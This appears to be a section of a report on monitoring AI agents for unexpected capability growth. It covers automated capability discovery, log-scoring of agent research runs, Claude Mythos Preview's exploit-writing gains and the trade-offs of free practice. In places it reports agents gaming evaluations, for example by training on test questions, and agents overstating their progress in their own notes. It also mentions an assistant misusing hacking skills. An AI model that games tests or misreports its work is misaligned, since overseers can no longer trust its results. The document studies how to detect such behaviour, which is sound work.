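A fixed list of unwanted abilities contains only what its writers thought of. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one language model, the scientist, look for unlisted abilities in another, the subject. The two can be the same model. The search repeats these steps:

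1. The scientist reads a random sample of the tasks found so far.
2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes the code to run and score them. It tries them on the subject and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks, and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

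With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, such as puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to do three simple sums in a row. Each task cost about 10 cents to create. People who checked the tasks considered 92% of them clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, which were slightly too generous and least reliable for very difficult tasks. A surprising new ability is most likely to appear on those difficult tasks, so a person should check any success there.

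The search records failures as well as successes and adapts to the subject, so the number of tasks it finds doesn't measure what the subject can do. With GPT-4o as the scientist, it found 1,395 tasks for Llama3-8B, a much weaker model. The results also depend on which model is the scientist. Claude Sonnet 3.5 found 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, more than twice as many as GPT-4o found for itself, and they were more unusual. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists.

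To use the method for monitoring, the assessor should also run every newly found task on the earlier checkpoints. An ability that the search first finds in June may have existed in January, and only testing the January checkpoint can show whether the agent has gained it since. The assessor can then add the tasks to the fixed sets. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they gave all 1,330 of GPT-4o's tasks to Llama3-8B unchanged.

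The search is never complete. After 5,000 rounds, about a fifth of the proposals were still interestingly new. The experiments also used single text questions, so this kind of search wouldn't find an ability that an agent shows only over hours of work in a browser. Newer models could run longer and harder searches, but they would need a safe place to run.

Training the searcher can help it find more. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a searcher that learns by reinforcement which questions expose failures in models that interpret images. It tried questions involving 126 skills, compared with at most 109 for the other methods, and the trained searchers found failures in 11 skills that the others never reached. Because this method looks for weaknesses, an assessor looking for unwanted abilities would have to reward the searcher for the agent's successes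 instead.

Such a search can also cause the growth it is meant to detect. Lu and colleagues suggest that models could train on the tasks it finds, and *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses similar prompts to generate new tasks while the models develop alongside them. An assessor who wants an independent check has to keep the monitoring tasks out of training.

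#### Reading an agent's research logs

The name of *Open-Endedness Bench* suggests a test of how an agent's skills grow. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, actually measure how well agents handle evidence during open-ended research. Their program reads the log of a run and links each statement the agent made to the experiments that tested it. It then scores four things:

- whether the agent's beliefs rest on results it has seen
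- whether its experiments answer the questions it wrote down
- whether it deals with ideas that turn out to be wrong
- whether it avoids cheating on the evaluation

It also describes six habits, such as whether the agent states a hypothesis before testing it. It doesn't measure what the agent can do afterwards or whether anybody needs those skills.

An agent's own notes about what it has learned are poor evidence of growth. Shi and colleagues studied 119 runs, some of which included a record of every experiment's true result. In one chip-design benchmark, only 29% of the experiments that agents described as improvements beat the best result so far. In attempts to train a small language model faster, the figure was 16%.

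Logs can also reveal unwanted behaviour that raises a score. Shi and colleagues' program flagged 10 of the 11 runs that one benchmark's own auditors had found to be cheating, for example by training a model on the test questions. It missed the other run because the script that created the training data was absent from the log, so the logs need to be complete.

### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

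In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared it with the company's earlier Opus 4.6 on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits, programs that take advantage of them, only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI examined about fifteen benchmarks and also found a major advance in developing exploits.

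According to Anthropic, this was transfer. Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Mythos Preview would resemble agent C in the earlier table.

An outside researcher disputes this. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) argues that the model probably practised cyberattacks directly, because it improved much more at hacking than in most other areas. Hacking also suits reinforcement learning, since a program can easily check whether an attack worked. But the researcher calls the essay highly speculative and says it is based on no inside information, so Anthropic's first-hand statement is the stronger evidence.

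Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5, a later model, for cybersecurity, yet it was better at cybersecurity than its predecessor. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of one set of tests, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5, but produced working exploits for only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. General programming skill thus seems to transfer readily to finding flaws, but less readily to exploiting them. The two models also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how Mythos Preview got its abilities.

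The dispute matters less for monitoring, because both explanations predict a large gain on a test of hacking. Anthropic noticed the gain because it already had such tests. An assessor should therefore test for dangerous abilities even if nobody is training the agent for them. The tests also need to be hard enough to show further gains. Mythos Preview succeeded at most of Anthropic's existing benchmarks, so Carlini and colleagues turned to undiscovered flaws in real software.

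Even an experienced developer's list has gaps. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that its checks before release had not detected such serious misbehaviour. It has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### Skills that may pay off later

One serious objection to treating growth on neutral tasks as waste is that the steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal, as Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011). In a maze, for example, the way out may first lead away from the exit, so a robot rewarded only for moving closer can get stuck in a dead end beside it. A robot that looks for new places to go may get out. Similarly, practising crosswords might one day help an assistant decipher the abbreviations on a client's receipts, and an owner who had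 stopped the practice wouldn't find out that it would have helped.

The runs that Shi and colleagues studied offer some support. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. In the chip-design benchmark, the fourth and later attempts at an idea used 36% of the experiments but produced only 10% of the real gains. These are correlations, and an agent that is doing well may have more ideas. All the ideas were also attempts at a set task, so the results support trying varied approaches to a goal more than they support practice without a goal.

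An agent that learns skills outside its intended uses gives up some practice at the intended ones. Cartoni and colleagues point out that robots that spread limited time over many tasks gain only shallow skill at each, and the same applies to software agents with limited budgets. Lehman and Stanley's argument is also strongest when nobody knows the route to the goal. Nobody may know how to design a new kind of chip, but people already know how to prepare an expense report, so direct practice is probably better for most of the accounting firm's work.

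An experiment can settle whether free practice is worthwhile in a particular case, which argument alone can't do because any skill might eventually turn out to be useful. The assessor takes one checkpoint, lets some copies practise freely and others practise only the intended tasks, and gives them all the same amount of practice. Suppose the copies that practised freely score 0.06 lower on the firm's work for the first three months and 0.04 higher from then on. If the firm sends the same number of requests every month, the higher scores will have made up for the early loss after seven and a half months. A firm that plans to replace its assistant after six months should choose focused practice, while one that will keep it for two years should let it explore.

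The test should include the requests that arrive during those months, since preparing for unforeseen work is the main reason to let an agent practise freely. If the free copies do better, a removal test can show whether the crosswords contributed. The owner should decide at the start how long to wait for a benefit, because without a deadline people can always say that a useless skill needs more time.

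Waiting is harder to justify for unwanted abilities. Password guessing might also help with some future request, but the assistant could use it on a client's account long before then.
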